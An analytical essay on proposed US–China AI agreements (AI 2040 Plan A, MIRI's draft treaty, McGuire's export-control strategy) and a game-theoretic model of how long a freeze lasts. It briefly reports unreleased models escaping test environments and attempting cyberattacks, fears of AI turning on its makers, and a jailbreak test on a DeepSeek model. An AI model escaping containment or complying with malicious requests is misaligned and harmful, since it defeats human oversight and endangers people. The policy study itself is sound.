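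Others want the talks to produce obligations. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent expected, but Bessent wanted to compare practices, while a requirement would force a company to delay or change a product. Supporters of a full treaty, such as Guerreschi, would go much further. They object to modest talks because both countries could share everything they know about testing and still race to build systems that neither can control. McGuire, by contrast, objects because he would rather put pressure on China than offer it terms.

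Even modest arrangements have been fragile. China cut off several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI incident channel would be most useful in such a crisis, when either government might mistake a malfunction for an attack, but past practice suggests that Beijing might not answer.

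## Proposals that let the lagging state draw level

The official talks have not covered limits on how powerful AI may become. Two research groups have proposed such limits in detail, and both accept that the United States would lose its lead. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe, published a draft treaty. In July 2026 forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario called Plan A, announced in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Neither group asks China for a concession outside AI. China's main concession would be to let the United States see what it has.

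### How Plan A would work

Plan A is a year-by-year story meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. The American government makes every choice that Plan A favours, while China's responses are meant to be realistic. In the story, an unchecked race would produce superintelligence in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040.

In the scenario, the United States and China make the deal in 2029, when the United States has a large lead in both models and chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write parts of the scenario, gives two reasons why China agrees: like the United States, it fears that AI is moving too fast, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be a gain. The two countries declare their chips and stop training new models for about six months.

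They also take joint control of the chip supply. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so Washington and Beijing could order these businesses to sell only to licensed customers, and each government could send inspectors to check. The two governments could find existing chips by looking for AI data centres, which are too large to hide easily, and by checking the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The proposal estimates that they would locate 98.5 percent of the chips. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating.

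Nobody outside China can count its chips that precisely today. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips alone make up anywhere from 1 to almost 7 percent of the world's total, and China would be reluctant to declare them.

The traced chips would go to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country could check monitoring devices. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion. Friedman is more doubtful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, pointing out that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

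### Shared research and a common ceiling

The proposal would also make nearly all advanced AI research public. Data centres that serve customers could keep most of their traffic private, but those that train models would have to reveal their code, experiments and methods. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. To prevent model theft, the proposal would limit the data leaving these sites to about one megabyte a second. Even at that rate, a model with two trillion one-byte weights could get out in 23 days if it had the whole channel. All outgoing data would therefore also be copied to a public database, where others might notice the theft.

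*AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, compares this with more secretive arrangements. Its rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak are:

- 67 percent if the research is public
- 47 percent if auditors release only redacted reports
- 14 percent if researchers and auditors have to stay inside the data centre

The proposal adopts the leakiest option on the view that bad regulation is more worrying than secret projects, and that outside experts could spot mistakes in public research. Another aim is for other countries to catch up. If companies in several countries had equally strong AI, no company or government could easily use it to dominate the rest.

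For China this is probably the most valuable part of the deal. Its developers now learn American methods through distillation, published papers and guesswork. Under Plan A they could read most of those methods and would have time to apply them.

From the early 2030s, American and Chinese companies would again train stronger models, but only up to a ceiling on capabilities. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. The leader would reach each new level first and then have to wait, so its lead would shrink to almost nothing. In the mid-2030s both would stop at AI as capable as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The proposal's argument for this over a complete stop is that a stop could collapse within about a decade.

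The paper also recommends a ban on releasing the weights of the most advanced models, which would mainly restrict China. One of its authors has since written that the plan would still work without this ban, so American negotiators could drop it in return for something else.

### The power to destroy each other's data centres

If the deal collapsed in 2035, both countries could race with far more compute than they had in 2029. *AI 2040 Plan A* would therefore make the new chips easy to destroy, an arrangement it calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China builds its own in Canada. The host countries receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy.

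The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted "continue" message from the rival country. If either government caught the other cheating, it could withhold the messages and attack the data centres. Each country would store roughly the compute it had before the deal where its rival could not reach it.

The authors don't expect all this to happen. Friedman reports that their individual estimates of Plan A's chances ranged from 3 to 15 percent, and that they put the risk of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48 percent. These figures imply a 2 to 8 percent chance that the two countries adopt the plan and keep it working well for a decade. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in late July, the range for Plan A "or something like it" was 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo also saw a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under the plan.

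### The draft superintelligence treaty

The MIRI treaty would stop the race instead of slowing it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
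| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

These limits are strict enough that the treaty would have banned both DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. The limits would also make most of the American advantage in chips useless for training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the banned amount in 23 days, and China already has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s.

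Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of 16, again at half speed, would need about four years to reach the banned level. Intelligence agencies and police would look for larger stocks using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have permanent physical access to the chips, at least at first. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, because better algorithms could otherwise get around the limits on training.

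An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. This would solve one problem of the Baruch Plan, under which most of the commission's members supported the United States. No majority could outvote China on a council of two, although the council could later admit other countries.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", risks leaking secrets through inspections, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think the race could kill everyone. They also value the lead less than most American officials do, since they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

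The treaty might not bring China level, however. It would allow people to keep using current AI, so the strongest American models could stay in use while the ban prevented China from training equivalents. The United States would give up the ability to extend its lead but might keep some of it. China could reasonably ask to catch up before the ban began, or to get access to the American models.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
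|---|---|---|
| China gives | A full account of its chips, access for auditors, its research secrets and control over its new data centres | A full account of its chips, access for inspectors, large training runs and some research |
| China gets | American algorithms, time to catch up and a hold over American data centres | An end to the American advance, the same training limit and a seat on the council |
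| The United States gives | Most of its algorithmic secrets and its lead | The ability to extend its lead |
| The United States gets | A slower race and a view into Chinese data centres | A halt to the race and a view into Chinese data centres |
| Neither side can take back | Published research and the locations of chips | What inspectors have learned |

### Why the United States would agree

Kokotajlo replies that AI threatens the country that builds it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to go off by accident and are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator. He thinks that under current conditions advanced AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers. He also sees a real chance that whoever controlled a superintelligence could end American democracy.

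A leader that believed this could accept a roughly equal deal. In the earlier worked example, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a race and demands 76 percent of the gains when it puts the race's risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. If it put that risk at 50 percent and the risk under a deal at 15 percent, close to Kokotajlo's figures, it would need at least 47 percent of the gains.

Scher and colleagues start from a 10 percent risk, an estimate they say many experts share, and still call the race unacceptable. Their position is consistent only if extinction is much worse than losing to China. At that risk, the leader in the example would accept an equal deal if it thought a catastrophe would be about five times as bad as winning would be good. Many people would consider a catastrophe that bad, but an American president who saw Chinese victory as nearly as bad as extinction would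 not.

Plan A expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. It also expects much of the executive branch to object to publishing the research, since governments seldom give a rival information it could use against them. The scenario gets around this opposition by assuming that the government follows its recommendations. Kokotajlo finds some encouragement in a petition that 1,000 employees of AI companies signed after the scenario appeared. In an August interview with Lawfare, he said the petition asked for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

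Friedman thinks the proposal avoids the hardest part of the bargain. The deal would attract Beijing because it offers access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, but Washington would probably refuse it for the same reasons. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment. Friedman adds that verification "cannot create a bargaining range" if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

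This is a strong objection to Plan A as written. The United States would give up most of what makes it the leader and get little in return beyond safety. But a follower that wanted Plan A could offer a side payment, or accept a lower ceiling than the leader's for some years. Plan A explores neither option, perhaps on the assumption that fear of AI will be enough to persuade Washington.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regrets writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. He believes Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well.

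If he is right, the United States could regulate first without losing much of its lead. But China would get a slower rival before it had conceded anything. Ukraine made a similar mistake in 1992, when it sent its tactical warheads to Russia without payment. The United States would be in a safer position than Ukraine was, because it could repeal its regulations if China did not respond.

### Whether China would think it needs a deal

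Whether China would accept such a deal depends on how Beijing sees its prospects. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions the assumption that China will fall behind. It accepts that the United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but notes that China leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots, electricity and many other fields. It also questions whether the American lead will grow, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and whether Chinese leaders would recognise the danger in time. China, as a rising power, might therefore reject what would be one of the most invasive agreements in history.

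One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. The author wrote that, in general, "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal". The critic accepted this point.

The reply holds only if both governments agree on which of them is behind. Published forecasts differ enough that each could expect to win, and if both do, neither will offer much. A deal would be most likely if both governments accepted the same measurements, but neither proposal can guarantee that.

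Friedman has another doubt, which the reply to the critic does not address. The paper predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will change its policy once it understands superintelligence, but the party might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that it controls to stronger AI under foreign inspection. Friedman notes that the party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, and that AI could increase its power at home even if China stayed behind the United States.

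The public evidence about Beijing's views is thin. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements, including a call by Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Such statements are easy to make, but the Carnegie Endowment pointed to more substantial evidence in May 2026. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said its results were similar to his company's. Carnegie still considered a grand bargain on AI "neither realistic nor desirable" and preferred narrow talks about the worst risks.

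### Who would settle disputes

Plan A gives each country detailed knowledge of what the other is doing, but no rule for deciding what to allow. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how AI can keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban.

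In the same essay, the critic objects that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with something more predictable. If a disagreement could end with each country destroying the other's data centres, both would want to know before signing how it would be resolved. Otherwise, the critic asks, is the plan to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis"? The critic doubts that any procedure would suit both governments, because an agreement with only two members has no tiebreaker and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

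The Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author also argued that, even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present race. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection. A government deciding whether to sign would compare the deal with its own prospects, and would count against the deal the chance of a crisis every time a company made a discovery.

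The MIRI treaty is less exposed to this problem because its default is a ban. If the two members of the council could not agree to relax a limit, it would presumably stay in place. They could still deadlock over an accusation of cheating or whether a research project was legal.

Friedman adds that other countries would bargain too, though Plan A calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy". Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply, and Canada and Mongolia might hesitate to host data centres that a great power had promised to destroy. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions, including some relief from export controls, and treat Plan A as a distant goal.

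### If the deal broke down

The most detailed criticism concerns what happens if the deal fails. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that Plan A restrains software while chips accumulate. The paper estimates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. An advance that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

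At that speed, a government that needed several days to detect cheating and choose a response might be too late. Signs of danger would also be unclear. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

Davidson worries most that a government would choose not to act. In the nuclear case, fear of retaliation keeps a country from striking. Under Plan A the same fear could keep it from destroying a cheater's data centres, because it would lose its own. Forethought gives the distribution of compute, in percent of the world's total:

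| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Plan A in 2040 | 35 | 20 | 45 |
| In storage, safe from destruction | 80 | 8 | 12 |

If the United States cheated and China responded as planned by destroying both countries' data centres, both would fall back on their stored chips, and the American advantage would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. China might do better to join the race. If China cheated, the same response would improve the United States' position in chips. The threat would therefore restrain China more reliably than the United States, which makes it a poor guarantee for a lagging state that worries about the leader breaking its word.

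The critical essay describes the opposite danger, that China would use the weapon for reasons unrelated to cheating. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, it might gain from destroying both countries' data centres. Both dangers could exist, since China might be reluctant to use the weapon in an AI race but tempted to in a trade war or a conflict over Taiwan.

The United States faces a different loss, because it could regain its advantage in chips but could not take back the secrets it had published. Davidson thinks China's industrial strength could make it dominant if the deal broke down after China had caught up. In the worked example, the leader gained from a deal only if the follower's chance of winning a later race stayed below about 56 percent. Plan A could raise China's chance above that level if China caught up in algorithms and kept its lead in manufacturing.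 Davidson still supports the basic idea because he thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI taking over much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

He suggests limiting chips and letting software improve slowly instead. If the deal then failed, the race would start with less compute, leaving more time to react. *Additional research for Plan A* is open to a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, and says it would be easier to enforce. But if the two countries stopped adding chips before China's share had grown, China would stay at about a tenth of the American total. It would have to accept a permanent disadvantage in hardware in return for better software, and Beijing would probably want something more.

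## Proposals that keep the lagging state behind

Plan A would end the American lead, and MIRI's treaty would stop the United States from extending it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants Washington to widen the lead first and negotiate afterwards. He thinks tighter export controls could lengthen the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If AI capabilities double every four months, as he says, a 24-month lead would make American models 64 times as capable as Chinese ones, up from about four times now.

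### McGuire's argument

McGuire set out this strategy before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He developed it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on 24 September while Xi was in Washington. The argument goes as follows:

1. Both governments care more about leading in AI than about reducing its risks.
2. China still believes it can overtake the United States, and it uses safety talks to seek American technology. In Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.
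3. A state that expects to catch up will not accept limits that might stop it. It would not keep them either, because nobody could verify them and it does not fear punishment.
4. Chinese AI depends on American computing power, so Washington can widen the lead by closing the loopholes in its controls.
5. Once China saw that it could not catch up, and that American AI endangered it, it would make concessions for even modest limits on the United States. It would then comply, because superior American models could expose cheating and help Washington punish it.

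McGuire sees two alternatives. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves well, or it could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of that crisis. He rejects both options as gambles, the first on China's goodwill and the second on a disaster. In the meantime he would keep talking to Beijing, but only about safety.

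McGuire supports the argument with history, claiming that no state behind in a strategically vital technology has accepted limits on it before concluding that it had lost the race. The Washington treaty fits this rule, since Japan expected to lose a building race and signed for that reason. The 1963 test ban fits less well, because the Soviet Union was then far behind in long-range missiles and still trying to catch up. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had already tested extensively. They could also keep testing underground, so the ban did little to hold the Soviet Union back. A lagging state may therefore sign early if the limit does not stop it from catching up.

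Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* makes a related objection, that McGuire treats talks on reducing risk as an arms-control negotiation. China can compare safety tests or report an accident without first admitting defeat.

His account of compliance is also one-sided. Better American models might deter China from cheating, but China would have no comparable way to detect or punish American cheating. A state two years behind would have to rely on Washington's word, as Libya did after it shipped its centrifuges to Tennessee.

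### Other versions of the strategy

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay by the American AI company, also calls for closing the loopholes, and aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months. McGuire wants the lead partly to get a deal, whereas Anthropic mainly wants it so that democracies, rather than the Chinese Communist Party, set the rules for AI. The essay contrasts two versions of 2028. In one, American models are at least a year ahead and Washington has leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the other, Chinese models are only months behind, and China gains on the United States by putting AI to use faster. The company supports safety talks and expects them to go best when the American lead is large, but it proposes no treaty terms and no limits on American AI.

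Anthropic also argues for a large lead because, in a close race, companies release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety results by 2025. In a CAISI test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These are serious concerns, but Anthropic competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict.

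In a May 2025 essay, Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very powerful AI, argues that the real goal for the United States is to "contain and verify". Even if the United States won the race, its better AI would not remove the danger from a Chinese AI that could disrupt American control of nuclear weapons, even occasionally. The United States would need China never to build certain kinds of AI, and a way to check that it had stopped trying. China has the same interest in restraining the United States.

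McGuire would rely on America's lead to make China comply, whereas Adler thinks even a winner would need verification. Adler notes that researchers have hardly studied how to confirm that a country is not developing something, and he wants heavy investment in such methods now. He agrees that China might give up only if America's lead were overwhelming, but doubts that the United States can count on having that lead. Verification methods could also support an agreement before anyone wins.

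In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) propose denying China chips, tools and talent without ever offering it a deal. McGuire thinks China avoids limits because it is behind, but Dodge and Hochberg think it seeks them because it is behind, in order to slow the United States and then cheat. These views can both be right, since McGuire has in mind limits on China's own models, while China's proposals would mostly constrain other countries' conduct.

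*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026, with Simon Goldstein) argues that China will never accept permanent second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a deal that slows both countries. This resembles NATO's 1979 decision to prepare missiles for deployment in Europe while offering to negotiate. China could avoid the pressure by agreeing to the deal, whereas under McGuire's plan the pressure comes first and the offer may come years later.

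### What four years of controls have done

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and its lead has hardly grown since. Epoch AI put the lead at an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview from July 2026, McGuire put it at six to eight months and said China was not falling further behind. Even the highest estimate from December, nine months, is half the shorter lead he wants.

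He attributes this to the loopholes. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American models. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres, a practice American law did not then restrict. By ChinaTalk's count, rented and smuggled chips make up about 52 percent of China's compute. Cutting off both would therefore halve that compute, though Washington could not recover the chips already smuggled into China.

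The controls have probably made Chinese AI weaker than it would otherwise be. Executives at Chinese AI companies say the shortage of compute is a main obstacle, even though their government has an interest in calling the controls futile. The shortage may get worse. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast, McGuire estimates that Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's and, based on Huawei's own plans, will be 17 times as good in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough chips at home to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

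Events will soon test that prediction. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres makes the test fairer, because China's largest source of compute was open until then. But distillation will still help China, and will help more as American models improve. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop it completely. He would instead deny China the chips it needs for the parts of training that distillation can't replace.

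### Whether pressure has made China readier to negotiate

Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks Beijing wanted to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that there would be no talks if China were leading (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But McGuire says China had long sought such a dialogue, so a recent increase in pressure does not explain its interest.

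China's position did not follow the size of the gap in 2026 either. It joined the dialogue in September, two months after K3 seemed to have closed much of the gap. In November, after the American lead had grown again, it still accepted no limit on the AI it may build. A few months is a short test, and an eight-month lead is not what McGuire has in mind. So far, though, pressure has at most helped to produce talks, not the limits he wants.

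Pressure may also make China suspicious of the talks themselves. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke wants the two governments to keep the talks separate from the economic contest.

Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast with McGuire, argues that the controls lost the United States China's cooperation. He says Washington could have proposed in 2022 that the two countries jointly keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, but instead it withheld chips and made China an adversary. McGuire replied that officials had considered this and judged joint management "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage. They also expected China to take the technology without cooperating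 in good faith. Mallaby had just visited China, where he found researchers and company heads debating how to keep AI under human control. Washington never made the offer, so neither man can show how Beijing would have answered.

### What a cornered follower might do

China has responded to the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models. It has also retaliated, most effectively with the rare-earth controls of 2025, which led Washington to suspend a new restriction within weeks. Maximum pressure would give China reason to retaliate again, and McGuire's plan works only if Washington can withstand the harm for several years.

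A follower that expected to lose permanently might also rush. Anthropic worries that a close race leads companies to neglect safety, but a Chinese developer with one last chance to catch up would have at least as much reason to skip safety tests.

The follower would have the most reason to act while the lead was still growing. In the earlier example, a race is worth 14 to a follower with a 20 percent chance of winning, but it would be worth 3.5 if that chance fell to 5 percent. Preventing the decline would therefore be worth up to 10.5, which could justify a costly theft or an attempt at sabotage. An acceptable deal could remove this incentive, but McGuire advised Trump to create the conditions for one first and not to seek it in Beijing.

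The risk that the lagging state will use force is harder to assess. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression. But that advantage can deter only once it exists, and preventive wars start earlier, while a declining state can still hope to change the outcome. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American pressure on Chinese AI could lead to conflict. China's nuclear weapons make a direct attack on the United States extremely dangerous for both countries, so sabotage or a crisis over Taiwan seems more likely. McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as a profound threat to its security so that it will negotiate, but the same fear could also lead China to act before the threat matures.

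### Whether a leader two years ahead would still want a deal

A larger lead would improve Washington's terms, but it could also weaken its interest in any agreement. In the worked example, a larger lead does not narrow the bargaining range by itself. But suppose a leader with a 95 percent chance of winning decided that its lead gave it time to be careful, and so lowered its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 30 percent to 10. A race would then be worth 85.5 to it (0.9 × 0.95 × 100), so it would demand at least 90 percent of the 95 that a deal is worth. The follower, which still puts the risk at 30 percent, values a race at 3.5 and could concede up to 96 percent of the 95. A deal would still be possible, but the bargaining range would shrink from 26 points to six.

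Anthropic's case for a lead is therefore in tension with McGuire's, because the more safety a lead provides, the less the leader needs China's agreement. The Trump administration already shows some reluctance to seek an agreement, even with a much smaller lead. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes officials holding the first dialogue while the president publicly rejected guardrails.

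A leader that feared its own models would still have a reason to negotiate. Salib and Goldstein recount that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September 2026, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. With a two-year lead, the United States could slow down for some time without being overtaken, but it might have much less than two years because a follower catches up faster when the leader stops. An agreement that also slowed China would therefore be useful. But Thorbecke observes that American companies' fiercest competition may come from one another, and a lead over China would not ease that. *The Hopium Wars* argues that "the only winners will be machines" if the United States fights China in a race to human-level AI.

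The spread of dangerous models gives even a confident leader a reason to talk. China publishes the strongest open-weight models, and a two-year lag would only delay the day when a terrorist could download a dangerous one. McGuire accepts that better algorithms could eventually let a small model on a home computer do the things governments fear most. He told Mallaby he did not think the United States had good answers to this. Chip controls would not stop such a model from running, so Washington would need China to restrict what its companies release.

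### When the pressure eases

If China complies because it fears American AI, its reason to comply weakens as it catches up. The American advantage in chips may not last long. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the controls on key technologies have a half-life of five to ten years, though they say the AI model Claude largely wrote that part of their article. An essay in Lawfare argues that new military technologies have usually spread quickly to rivals able to build them, and that AI will spread even faster. A bargain made under pressure can also leave a grievance, as the naval ratio did in Japan.

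McGuire could reply that a deal would preserve the lead if the controls stayed in place. But China would then have to accept both limits on its AI and continued restrictions on its chips, which would make the deal harder to sign. Verification is a more reliable basis for a deal because inspectors could find a violation even after the gap had closed. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* combines the two approaches. It proposes extending the American lead to gain time and leverage while developing the technology to check agreements between countries that distrust each other.

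Washington may ease the pressure before any deal is reached. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes an administration that has no coherent strategy for technology competition and is "auctioning access to the highest bidder". McGuire's proposal depends on Beijing concluding that it cannot catch up, but Washington relaxed its chip controls three times in 2025, which gives Beijing good reason to wait for the next exception.

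## How long a freeze between unequal powers can last

A freeze stops both states' models from improving but need not stop either from building data centres. The more chips the follower has, the faster it could catch up by cheating, so a freeze that is safe for the leader at first can become unsafe even while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate when this happens. In its main example, both states have reason to keep a freeze for almost 19 months. If the leader could expect 60 percent of the control over AI instead of half, this period falls to about three months.

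### Why catching up takes longer than the raw lead

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States has a raw lead of four to eight months over China. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, because there would be no new American models or algorithms to copy.

In Gan's model the follower closes the gap in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount each month, and learning from the leader closes a fixed fraction of whatever gap remains. The catch-up time is then

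T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

- T* is the number of months the follower needs to reach the halted leader.
- G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader halts.
- δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that learning from the leader closes each month.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research.
- u is the ratio of learning to own research at the moment of the halt, and ln is the natural logarithm.

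A raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. If the gap is 100 points, the follower at first gains about 17 points a month, 13 of them by learning from the leader. After six months it is still 31 points behind and gains only 7.5 points a month, because there is less left to learn. It needs another six months to catch up.

On these figures, China gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader. Nobody has measured this share; Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year. If the raw lead were eight months instead of six, the share would be 58 percent.

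### The two tests of an agreement

Each government in the model chooses between complying and secretly advancing. Survival is worth 1 to it and full control of AI is worth another 4, of which each state expects half. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both comply, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives each state the following payoffs:

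- both comply (C): 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- it advances alone and the other does not respond (B): 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race (R): 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- it waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Both states prefer a freeze to a race, but each would do best by cheating alone. Inspectors discourage cheating by detecting it at an average rate of m times a month. If they detect it within the response window w, the time in which the other state can still act, that state restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff. If the follower advances secretly, w is the catch-up time minus any delay in the leader's restart.

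An agreement has to pass two tests. There must be enough monitoring to deter cheating:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(B − R) / (C − R)]

Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and in the example it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. The monitoring must also cost each state less than it gains from the freeze:

m ≤ (C − R) / η

where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27. At the start of the freeze, with a window of 12 months, deterrence takes 0.032 findings a month. The two states would pay for up to 0.056, so the agreement passes. This makes a freeze possible but not certain, because if each state expects the other to race, racing is still its best choice.

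Surprisingly little monitoring is enough to make cheating a bad bet. At the required 0.032 findings a month, inspectors would catch a cheater within the year only 32 percent of the time, so a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even with the most monitoring both states would pay for, it would have an even chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they would pay for. A government more concerned with preventing even one successful breakout than with having good odds would therefore find the agreement inadequate.

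### How growing compute ends the agreement

In the example, compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. The follower obeys the freeze and the gap between the two states' models stays the same, but each month a secret programme could close that gap faster:

| Month of the freeze | Catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed |
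|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The two states would still pay for monitoring only up to a level of 0.056. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, it would cost more than the freeze is worth. The states would get no warning from test scores, because the leader would still appear as far ahead as on the first day.

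Gan varies the example to see what moves this date:

| Change | Last month in which both support the freeze |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supported |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supported |

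Half-price monitoring is enough for the entire three-year freeze in the example, because after month 31.8 a cheater would not have time to catch up before the scheduled end. Matched safety research instead lowers the risk of catastrophe while both states comply, from 10 percent to an assumed 6.8 percent, which makes the freeze more valuable and cheating less tempting.

The catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stop shrinking if an agreement also stopped the growth of chip stocks. This supports Tom Davidson's suggestion to limit chips instead of software. Scher and colleagues would ban research into better AI chips but let factories keep making current ones. They considered destroying the existing chips and closing the supply chain, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They decided that this was not clearly worthwhile, because they expect inspectors to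 be able to track chips.

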